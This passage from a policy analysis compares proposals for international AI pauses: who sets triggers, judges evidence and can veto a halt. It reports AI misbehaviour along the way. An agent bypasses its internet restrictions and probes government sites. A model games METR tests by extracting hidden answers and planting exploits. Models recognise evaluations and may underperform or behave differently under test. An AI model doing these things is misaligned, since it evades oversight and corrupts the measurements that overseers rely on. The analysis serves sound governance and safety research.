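Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection applies to every proposal in which one body can order a halt. Vetoes like those in the MIRI draft are one answer, though they also protect dangerous runs. Mowshowitz worries more about weak officials than overbearing ones. He asks who would decide what a company's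 mandatory risk report must contain and whether the report was good enough, and he expects that a company determined to evade the rule could write a report that formally complied with it.

### What Washington has assigned

Before the employees published their letter, American officials had already restricted models because of their capabilities. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. Officials then determined that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide access into tiers. The government made the finding in both cases. The restrictions covered access to finished models, however, and halting training would be a much larger step.

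The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, relies on the companies instead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

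None of these four layers includes a capability level at which work must stop. The company's own board committee makes the final decision, and the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore test the same ability in different ways and reach opposite conclusions. The signatories are to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually reduce this problem.

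On 4 October Trump announced a coordinating body of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. An executive order signed on the same day as the accord gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". A definition that follows the order would do little to establish a trigger, because the order tells agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it would cover ordinary systems as well as dangerous ones.

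### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

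Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later said one result was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

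These accounts of the talks don't mention a trigger or who would decide that one had been reached. Under the incident channel, the country where an incident happens will presumably decide whether it is serious enough to report. These reports are poor evidence of a rival's conduct, because a government that was breaking an agreement would hardly report it to the other. Exchanging test methods could be more useful for judging models, because if both governments ran the same test, they could at least argue about the same result.

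Export controls complicate any mutual pause. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. These restrictions protect the American lead, which makes a pause acceptable to Washington, but they give Beijing reason to suspect that a pause would only preserve its disadvantage. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls.

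Amodei has also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The writer Scott Alexander asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and Mowshowitz repeats the request. Amodei's three stated reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals, so proof that China had stopped might not change his mind.

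| Plan | Condition | Who declares that it holds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month pause and convention | The intelligence explosion has begun | Expert panel; nobody named to appoint it | The United States halts frontier development for a month |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None stated | Nobody named | Governments develop tools for a later slowdown |
| Three-step plan of September | A company exceeds agreed limits | Evaluators check conduct; nobody named to declare a breach | Not stated |
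| Waiting period proposed in November | A company has trained a new frontier model | No finding of danger needed; an agency may extend the wait | 60 to 90 days before the model may help build successors |
| White House accord | The company's controls have failed | The company's own team, auditor and board committee | The company fixes the problem |
| US–China talks | A serious incident has occurred | Presumably the country where it occurred | That country alerts the other |

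### Pledges judged by the party that made them

Companies have also made conditional pause pledges, and have decided for themselves when the conditions applied. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

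The old promise depended only on Anthropic's models and safeguards, while the new policy also depends on its rivals, and Anthropic judges all of these itself. There is a real argument for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to a less careful one. But if leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it considers significant, so the policy would seldom require a pause.

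Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in November, postponing pretraining of its next model until January and putting general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker. He wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

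Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that exempts safety research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as noting that 14 days is far shorter than the period Amodei wants written into law. Anthropic chose the reason for each restriction, its length and the test for ending it.

The delay came after Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone can improve its own safety but cannot make its competitors wait.

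OpenAI's pauses in August followed the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It paused again in September for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It therefore identified the failure, ordered the halt and kept control over when to lift it.

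OpenAI paused in September because its safeguards had failed, not because a model had reached a stated level of capability. An agreement with only capability triggers would not have required that pause. Drafters could add incidents to the list of triggers, and an incident such as an escape from network restrictions is easier to establish than a general level of ability. The agreement would then have to require companies to report such incidents, because outsiders usually learn of them from the company.

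These pauses were real sacrifices that no regulator had imposed, and Anthropic's went further than its February policy appears to require. But they give rivals little reason to join, because a company that can end its pause whenever it is satisfied cannot assure them how long the pause will last.

Amodei's broadest promise has the same weakness. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a change in Anthropic's own beliefs. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why the company would notice if it were wrong. METR's six researchers might notice before the company's leaders, but under the September plan they would verify and report, and Anthropic would still decide whether to stop.

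## The choices that recur, and one case put through the proposals

A company that judges its own pledge holds all five powers over the trigger. An international agreement would take away at least some of them, and published proposals differ widely on who would hold those powers instead. The table compares twelve proposals. It leaves out plans for national regulators, such as ControlAI's, and the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, which would assess a country's rules rather than the state of AI. "Not stated" means that the text does not assign the task to anyone, even in general terms.

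| Proposal | Setting the trigger | Gathering the evidence | Making the finding | Ordering the halt | Blocking the order | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (2025) | Text; both governments must accept lasting changes | Technical body | Technical body | Technical body | Either government | New runs wait; a run under way continues |
| MIRI's earlier draft | Text; a majority of a council of fifteen may change it | Agency | Agency | Agency | Council, presumably by majority | A run may begin after 30 days without a reply |
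| OpenAI (2023) | Not stated | International authority | Not stated | Authority, for deployment | Not stated | Not stated |
| PauseAI (2024) | Treaty | Agency and independent testers | Agency | Agency, by refusing approval | Not stated | Runs do not begin |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Treaty; a future agency adjusts it | States | Not stated | States | Not stated | The cap stays where it is |
| Conditional Treaty (2025) | Safety institutes | Safety institutes and auditors | Safety institutes | States, or the institutes | Not stated | Unclear |
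| Framework Convention (2024) | Council | Commission, agency and national bodies | Commission, for types of AI | Council | Not stated | The most cautious reasonable estimate applies |
| MAGIC (2023) | Not stated | Laboratory | Not stated | Laboratory | Not stated | Work stops |
| Centre for Future Generations (2025) | Governments, on a draft by leaders and experts | Laboratory, with expert audits | Not stated | Governments or director | A minority of governments, size not fixed | Larger runs wait |
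| Brundage (2024) | Members | Members' companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Work slows for a time |
| Forethought (2026) | Two-thirds of votes | Not stated | Expert committee, for AGI only | Members, probably by majority | United States | Training continues; release waits |
| One-month pause (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Expert panel | United States | Not stated | Development continues |

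Twenty of the 72 cells read "Not stated". Eight are under blocking an order, five under the finding, three under setting the trigger, two under evidence, and one each under the halt and the default. Drafters have evidently thought most about who would order a halt to a dangerous run and least about who could block that order. Only MIRI's two drafts have an answer in every column.

Someone may still be able to block even where the cell under blocking is empty. Under the Conditional Treaty, for example, governments carry out the pause, so the government that hosts the developer can block it by doing nothing. A host government could refuse under either the Conditional Treaty or MIRI's 2025 draft, though the MIRI draft looks weaker because it grants a veto openly.

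### Who makes the finding

Seven proposals name who would decide that a trigger has been reached. Six choose technical staff or appointed experts, and PauseAI names an agency without specifying which part of it would decide. None chooses a council of states, although the IAEA uses one for its findings. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council "emulates" the IAEA's Board of Governors, and like the Board it can find that a member has broken the agreement. But the technical body judges whether a model is dangerous, and the Council's members can only veto its judgement.

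Several AI proposals would therefore have technical staff make a judgment that the IAEA's staff have preferred to leave to governments. One defence is that a finding about undeclared plutonium implies that a government has broken its word, while a finding about a model may not imply that anyone has done wrong. But if a finding about a model stops a project worth billions, the staff who made it will face much the same hostility.

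One survey of proposed institutions helps explain why proposals so often leave out this power. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals by function into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distributing benefits. None of the seven covers deciding that AI development has become too dangerous to continue. That decision falls somewhere between scientific consensus, which produces assessments but no orders, and enforcement, which assumes that somebody has already found a breach.

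Sorting by function also groups together plans that would distribute power very differently. The review lists both "CERN for AI" and a Multilateral AGI Consortium under joint research, beside precedents such as the Human Genome Project. A laboratory with the sole right to build advanced AI would also have to police everyone else. The closest precedent on the list is the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed but never created.

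*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four bodies with the same gap. Only the standard-setting body comes close to having the power to halt anything, and even that body only might monitor compliance.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports doubts that an "IAEA for AI" could keep up with the technology, and the suggestion that a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions, may emerge instead. Each of the five powers could then sit in a different organisation, with no text explaining how they fit together. The world was roughly in this position by late 2026. A UN panel assessed published evidence, safety institutes tested some models, Washington and Beijing were setting up a channel for incidents, and companies decided when to stop.

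### Staff measure and governments decide

In five of the twelve proposals, technical staff gather the evidence and governments make the final decision on a halt. These five are the two MIRI drafts, the Conditional Treaty, the Framework Convention and the Centre for Future Generations' proposal for a laboratory. Miotti and Wasil's proposal would leave both jobs to states. The Forethought and MacAskill proposals also let governments decide, but do not assign anyone to gather the evidence. The other four do not specify what governments could do once the staff had reached a conclusion.

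Scher and colleagues defend the division by saying that their design "centralizes only those few functions which must be centralized". They also expect militarily and economically powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their interests. A government is more likely to admit foreign inspectors if it knows they cannot shut down its industry against its will.

The drawback is that the people who understand a test result best cannot make a halt last. A Director-General who expects a veto also has reason to order pauses only in the clearest cases, because each order a government overrules makes the next easier to overrule. Governments would then see few vetoes and might conclude that the system was working.

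### Numbers for compute, judgement for capability

Four proposals set a numerical compute limit: both MIRI drafts, PauseAI's, and the 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil. None of the twelve proposals specifies a test result that would show that a model had reached a capability trigger. The 2025 MIRI draft counts FLOP as either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, which closes the 2023 treaty's loophole for low-precision training. But it describes dangerous abilities only as "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and in MIRI's shorter summary the technical body would pause a run "if alarmed by its findings". OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability, which the company wrote for its own use, is more specific than either phrase.

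Scher and colleagues favor numerical limits partly because it is difficult to predict what a model will do. They also argue that numbers prevent diplomatic disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They also note that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

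But those limits, set in kilotons, applied to the weapons' explosions, whereas a limit in FLOP applies to part of the effort that goes into a model, and the results of that effort can change suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They warn that another such jump might come with little notice. If one happened despite their proposed ban on research, a permitted run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could match a run of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the older methods, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

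Leaving officials to judge capability lets them respond to an ability that nobody thought to list. It also means the US or Chinese government could accept every test result and still deny that the results were worrisome.

### What a deadlock preserves

In the table, deadlock favours continuing under five proposals, because action needs agreement: both MIRI drafts, the 2023 treaty, Forethought's project and the one-month pause. It favours waiting or stopping under four others: PauseAI's proposal, the Framework Convention, MAGIC and the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory. Brundage expects only a temporary slowdown, deadlock under the Conditional Treaty could favour either outcome, and OpenAI's post has no default.

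A deadlock usually preserves whatever is already happening, so its effect depends on whether it comes before or after a run begins. The MIRI draft shows this most clearly, because the same two governments can prevent a run by disagreeing before it starts and can let a run continue by disagreeing about whether to pause it.

Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues made restriction the default when there is uncertainty. A factory must stop producing AI chips if the technical body cannot track them, and may restart only when the body declares the monitoring acceptable. Governments must give the technical body 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and must wait for its approval. Selling chip-making equipment, even between members, needs the agreement of both governments. A disagreement would therefore block such a sale, but it would not stop the training of a suspicious model.

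The drafters want to protect the limits from pressure to relax them, and also to restrain "overzealous actors", who might impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. These are good reasons to make permanent rules hard to change, but they don't apply well to a pause, which delays one developer and ends when the technical body thinks it safe to continue. The drafters could have given a pause the same default as chip factories, where work stops until somebody is satisfied.

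### Decisions left for later

Seven proposals leave the trigger, or an essential part of it, to a document or body that does not exist yet. In Miotti and Wasil's proposal, a future agency would adjust the thresholds. The Framework Convention leaves its rules on AI safety to a protocol, and the Conditional Treaty leaves its compute threshold to the safety institutes. In the plans from the Centre for Future Generations, Brundage and Forethought, members would adopt the tests and safeguards after agreeing to work together. The MIRI draft leaves the details of monitoring a training run to an annex, so a reader cannot tell which tests might lead to a pause.

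The drafters have reasonable excuses. Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses that need further study, and they list funding research on "trigger points" among the useful steps for today. They compare their annexes with the NPT, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

Scholefield and colleagues report a more general argument for framework conventions, made by Villalobos and Maas. Such a treaty lets governments make firm commitments where they agree and looser ones where political will or technical knowledge is lacking. Because it may be too broad, Villalobos and Maas advise governments to list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, and to specify in advance how they will verify compliance.

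Governments often fail to return to issues they postponed. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody has amended the NPT or formally amended the Outer Space Treaty, and parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have relied on non-binding measures from its five-yearly conferences. The IAEA's inspection agreements are a more encouraging precedent, because governments did conclude them. But those agreements settled how inspectors would verify a prohibition already in the treaty, whereas several of the AI proposals postpone the prohibition itself.

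Scher and colleagues also outline a possible path in six stages, with the treaty taking effect in the fourth. The first stage consists of declarations and early information-sharing. The second adds secure channels and annual confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would fit here. Negotiations on training limits begin only in the third. The longer the early stages take, the more likely it is that one of the negotiating countries will already host a model that the proposed trigger would stop.

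### One run under five sets of rules

Suppose an American company is training a model and plans to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Halfway through, a test on a checkpoint shows that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The test takes place on day 0.

The run uses half the compute of MIRI's Strict Threshold, so MIRI's draft permits it with the approval of both countries' inspectors. This is only because the model is new. The draft limits further training of a model from before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, so a run of this size on such a model would be illegal regardless of the test result.

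Such a run would also be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. If larger clusters were equally efficient, 1,000 H100s would finish the whole run in just under six days and the second half in about three. The second half would take about seven hours with 10,000 chips and about 29 days with 100. A power to stop the run is useful only if somebody can use it before the run ends.

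| Rules | Who outside the company learns of the test | Earliest stop | Who can block it | Time limits in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Technical body, then both governments | Day 0, by the technical body | Either government, from day 0 | None for the order or the veto; 30 days for an emergency change to a threshold |
| IAEA-style board | Inspectors, if they have access | After a finding and a Security Council decision | Any permanent member of the Security Council | No fixed number of days |
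| Conditional Treaty | A safety institute, if the run is above the threshold | When states act on the institutes' verdict | Not stated; the host could fail to act | None |
| Joint laboratory | Its own staff on day 0, if the run is theirs | Day 0, by the director | United States, in Forethought's version | Quarterly reports to governments, in one version |
| One-month pause | Nobody, unless the company tells them | When the expert panel decides | Not stated | None for the panel; the pause lasts a month |

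#### The MIRI draft

The technical body can ask for checkpoints, but Article IV does not require the company to report its own test results, so the body learns of the ability on day 0 only if its own staff ran the test. The body can order a pause at once, and the United States can veto the order the same day.

The Director-General could also make an emergency change that immediately lowers the Strict Threshold to 10^23 FLOP, which would put the run at five times the limit. Article IV requires a government that discovers an oversized run to halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The American government would then have to halt the run on day 0, without a pause order that Washington could veto.

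This route works only if emergency changes apply to runs that inspectors have already approved and neither government can cancel such a change within its thirty days. The draft is unclear on both points. Even if both conditions hold, the lower threshold would lapse on day 30 unless both governments accepted it. With 1,000 chips, the company could finish the model by day 33, although the draft leaves open whether the company would still need the technical body's approval to restart.

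China could meanwhile complain under Article XI. The United States would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If it had vetoed the pause, the run would have ended on day 3. Inspectors could also arrive too late if the cluster were larger. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach any declared data centre within 12 hours from an international airport, but 10,000 chips would finish the run in less time than that.

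#### An IAEA-style board

A board modelled on the IAEA's could act only if its treaty made the capability, or a refusal to let inspectors test for it, a breach. Suppose the treaty did, and a majority of the governments voting could find a breach.

In the IAEA's fastest case, in 1993, 51 days passed between the Director General's request to visit two North Korean sites and the Board's finding, and 40 more before the Security Council adopted its resolution. At the same speed, the finding about the American model would come on day 51 and the resolution on day 91, long after even 100 chips had finished the run. The United States could veto the resolution anyway. The finding might still make the company's customers and other governments wary of the finished model.

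#### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold to the safety institutes, and whether anyone outside the company learned of the test would depend on it. If the institutes adopted 10^21 FLOP, the lowest threshold in the proposals that the review covers, or Bilge's 10^23, the company would have to accept audits. If they adopted Trager's 10^24 or PauseAI's 10^25, the run would fall below the threshold, and the company could lawfully keep the result to itself.

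Above the threshold, an institute would test the model at intervals that the institutes approve. Monthly tests would miss a six-day run. The institutes could avoid this by setting the intervals in FLOP. A test after every 5 × 10^22 FLOP would give ten tests in this run, however many chips the company used. After a bad result, member states would have to ensure a pause, but the treaty sets no deadline. It provides no formal way to block the pause, but if a government took a week to issue the order, the run would already have finished.

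#### A joint laboratory

If a joint laboratory did the run, its staff would know the result on day 0, and its director could stop work that afternoon. The run would be small for a laboratory with the budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposes, so it would probably not have needed a vote beforehand. Under the Centre's blueprint, the governments might first learn of the test from a quarterly report, about 90 days later.

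In Forethought's version, the United States could probably use its 52% of the votes to continue, unless the leader of another founding country could use a kill switch without the others' agreement. MAGIC's rule is stricter, since the laboratory would have to stop building unless there was proof of safety.

The advantage disappears if the company is outside the laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues report that under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, only MAGIC could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. A private run half that size would remain legal, and MAGIC would have no right to the test results.

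#### The one-month pause

MacAskill's panel would decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun, and one model that can break into networks would be weak evidence of that. The company would not have to tell the panel about the test, and the panel would have no deadline for a decision. If the panel decided that the explosion had begun, the company and every other American developer would have to stop, and could resume a month later.

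The outcome would be different if the same run were in China, because only the United States would have promised in advance to pause. The Chinese government could let the run finish, but under MacAskill's plan it would lose its seat at the convention.

#### Beside the 25 days of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to go from announcing that it could not rule out that Astra had met the Critical level to finding that it had. Suppose the technical staff in each scheme suspected this American model as quickly as OpenAI did and took as long to be sure.

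The MIRI draft would allow a pause on suspicion, since a worrisome ability is enough. OpenAI did something similar when it paused some internal work on the day of its first warning. The Conditional Treaty could produce a stop on either day, depending on which of its two sentences governments followed. If they waited until the institutes had determined that the risk was unacceptable, the order would come on day 25. A company with 1,000 chips would have finished the model on day 3 and could have completed three more runs of the same size by day 25.

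The two fixed periods in these texts, MIRI's thirty days and MacAskill's month, are only slightly longer than OpenAI's 25 days. If the Director-General lowered the threshold on the first suspicion, the United States and China would have five days to agree on a permanent limit after the staff became certain. If a one-month pause began on the first suspicion, the convention would have about as little time.

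OpenAI was also examining its own model, with full access and without a foreign government disputing the results. Inspectors from another country would have less access and would probably need longer.

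## Questions the proposals leave unanswered

The timetable for the American run depended on a clear test result. Many results are less clear, and a government that wanted the run to continue would dispute them.

### One model, three readings

The proposals name no test result that would meet a capability trigger, so technical staff would have to choose one. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that illustrates how much could depend on their choice. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

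Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

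If a treaty set its trigger at a time horizon of 24 hours, whether Sol met it would depend on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Trigger of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Met |

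METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Cheating could be scored as a failure, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. It could also be scored as a success, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is a skill that a trigger for cyberattack should catch. Leaving out the attempts that involve cheating avoids the dispute but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. In most of the proposals, the technical staff would choose the scoring method, even where governments had set the threshold.

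The problem grew as models improved. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, clearly below 24 hours.

Drafters could specify in the treaty both the scoring method and which end of the interval counts. Whether METR counted cheating as failure or left it out, Sol would meet a trigger that required the upper end to exceed 24 hours, but not one that required the lower end to exceed 24 hours.

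Another option is to restrict things that are easier to measure. Aaron Scher, who is also the MIRI draft's first author, suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that an agreement might allow no more than 5% of a model's training data to be computer code, and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check the share of code using methods that researchers are still developing, but the test score would raise the same questions as Sol's.

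Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks restrictions could be based directly on capability. They might cover systems that can copy themselves without help or do a large fraction of today's mental work. But Finke says that nobody has defined capability levels that would withstand developers' attempts to get around them, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

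The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for stopping a technology early, bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A finding of violation therefore depends on what the designers intended rather than on a measurement. This test would not work for a general-purpose model, whose developers may not intend or even know about its most dangerous abilities.

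### Who has to prove what

Choosing the upper or lower end of METR's interval determines who bears the risk created by the uncertainty. The MIRI draft allows a pause when monitoring "indicates" worrisome abilities, but does not state how strong the indication must be. MAGIC and PauseAI do not define what would be sufficient proof of safety, and the Conditional Treaty contradicts itself about who must prove what. The conservative-estimate rule of Cass-Beggs and colleagues comes closest to a usable standard of proof.

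A small calculation shows how much the standard matters. Suppose that 5% of models of a certain size are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1), and each clean result multiplies them by about 0.22 (0.2 ÷ 0.9).

| Test results | Chance that the model is dangerous | If the decider must show that danger is more likely than not | If the developer must show that the chance is below 1% |
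|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | Continues | Stops |
| One positive | 30% | Continues | Stops |
| Two positive | 77% | Stops | Stops |
| One clean | 1.2% | Continues | Stops |
| Two clean | 0.3% | Continues | Continues |

If every model took two tests, a standard that requires proof of danger would stop 64% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. A standard that requires proof of safety would stop 96% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones. The first is Carlson's standard for nuclear diversion. Governments that adopted it for AI without discussion would let a model continue after a single positive test.

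A halt also depends on claims that no test of a model can establish. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into a series of claims, including that developers can reach ASI with current techniques. A decision to stop AI development by treaty depends on two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. According to the paper, the book argues these two "far less fully".

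Proving that a model has reached a capability trigger may not settle whether a halt is needed. A council's staff might prove that a model can break into well-defended networks, and the developer could accept this but argue that tighter security or a limited release would be enough. OpenAI took that position on Astra. A treaty could make a halt follow automatically from the finding, or it could require the council to compare a halt with the alternatives. In the second case, the council would also need a standard of proof for the comparison.

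Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting AI research. The Act restricted all information about making atomic weapons from the moment somebody created it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission determined that publishing it would not harm national security. The government's 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have tested whether the Act was constitutional, but the government dropped the case, so the question is still unresolved.

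### Models that recognise a test

The calculation treated the two tests as independent and assumed that a dangerous model would fail each of them 80% of the time. Both assumptions no longer hold if a model can detect that it is being tested and hides its capabilities. If testers flagged only 10% of dangerous models, the same share as of safe ones, the chance that a model is dangerous would stay at 5% however many tests it passed.

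Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. It asked 12 models whether each transcript came from a test, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

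The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each company's series scored highest, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. An earlier study by Needham and others (2025) used different transcripts and reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which models act as agents.

These scores show what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. Researchers also check how often models mention being tested without being asked. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a rate of roughly 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may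 recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only weakly reassuring.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites work on models with openly available weights in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on their answers.

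Most of these studies examine how a model behaves, while a capability trigger depends on what it can do. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of ability, but the documented cases also include models that scored too well. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a web research test. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of a model using such knowledge to cheat. A model that recognises a test could therefore look more or less capable than it is. Both errors could affect decisions under the MIRI draft, as could changes in behaviour, because the draft allows either abilities or behaviour to justify a pause.

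The MIRI draft has no rule for cases where testers cannot reach a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Since a pause under the draft requires a worrisome result, a run would presumably continue in such a case.

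Better access would help inspectors find out how a model behaves outside tests. Hua and others (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Inspectors would need access to a model's internal workings to do the same. OpenAI's 2023 post would let an international authority inspect systems, but does not specify whether that includes their internals. Under the MIRI draft, a government cannot examine a model trained in another country unless the owner agrees. The American and Chinese governments might therefore have to decide whether to veto a pause based on tests that neither could repeat on the other's models.

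Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how easily models can recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit called TRACE, which replaces a general capability score with a narrower claim that takes account of the model's ability to recognise tests. Both proposals would make the limits of a finding clearer, but a council would still have to decide how to act on a finding with those limits.

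METR raises a harder problem for inspectors, which is that a model that misbehaves less may have learned to avoid detection. METR took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried. It considers it impossible to check whether a model has learned to avoid detection in an ordinary test before release, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

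Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, as a precedent. Each side had to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, and any playback equipment and formatting information needed to read it. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to hand over the raw records of their own tests and the tools for interpreting them. The missile data were easier to trust, however, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

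### Judges with something to lose

METR could test Sol only because OpenAI let it. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusion. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It published its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms.

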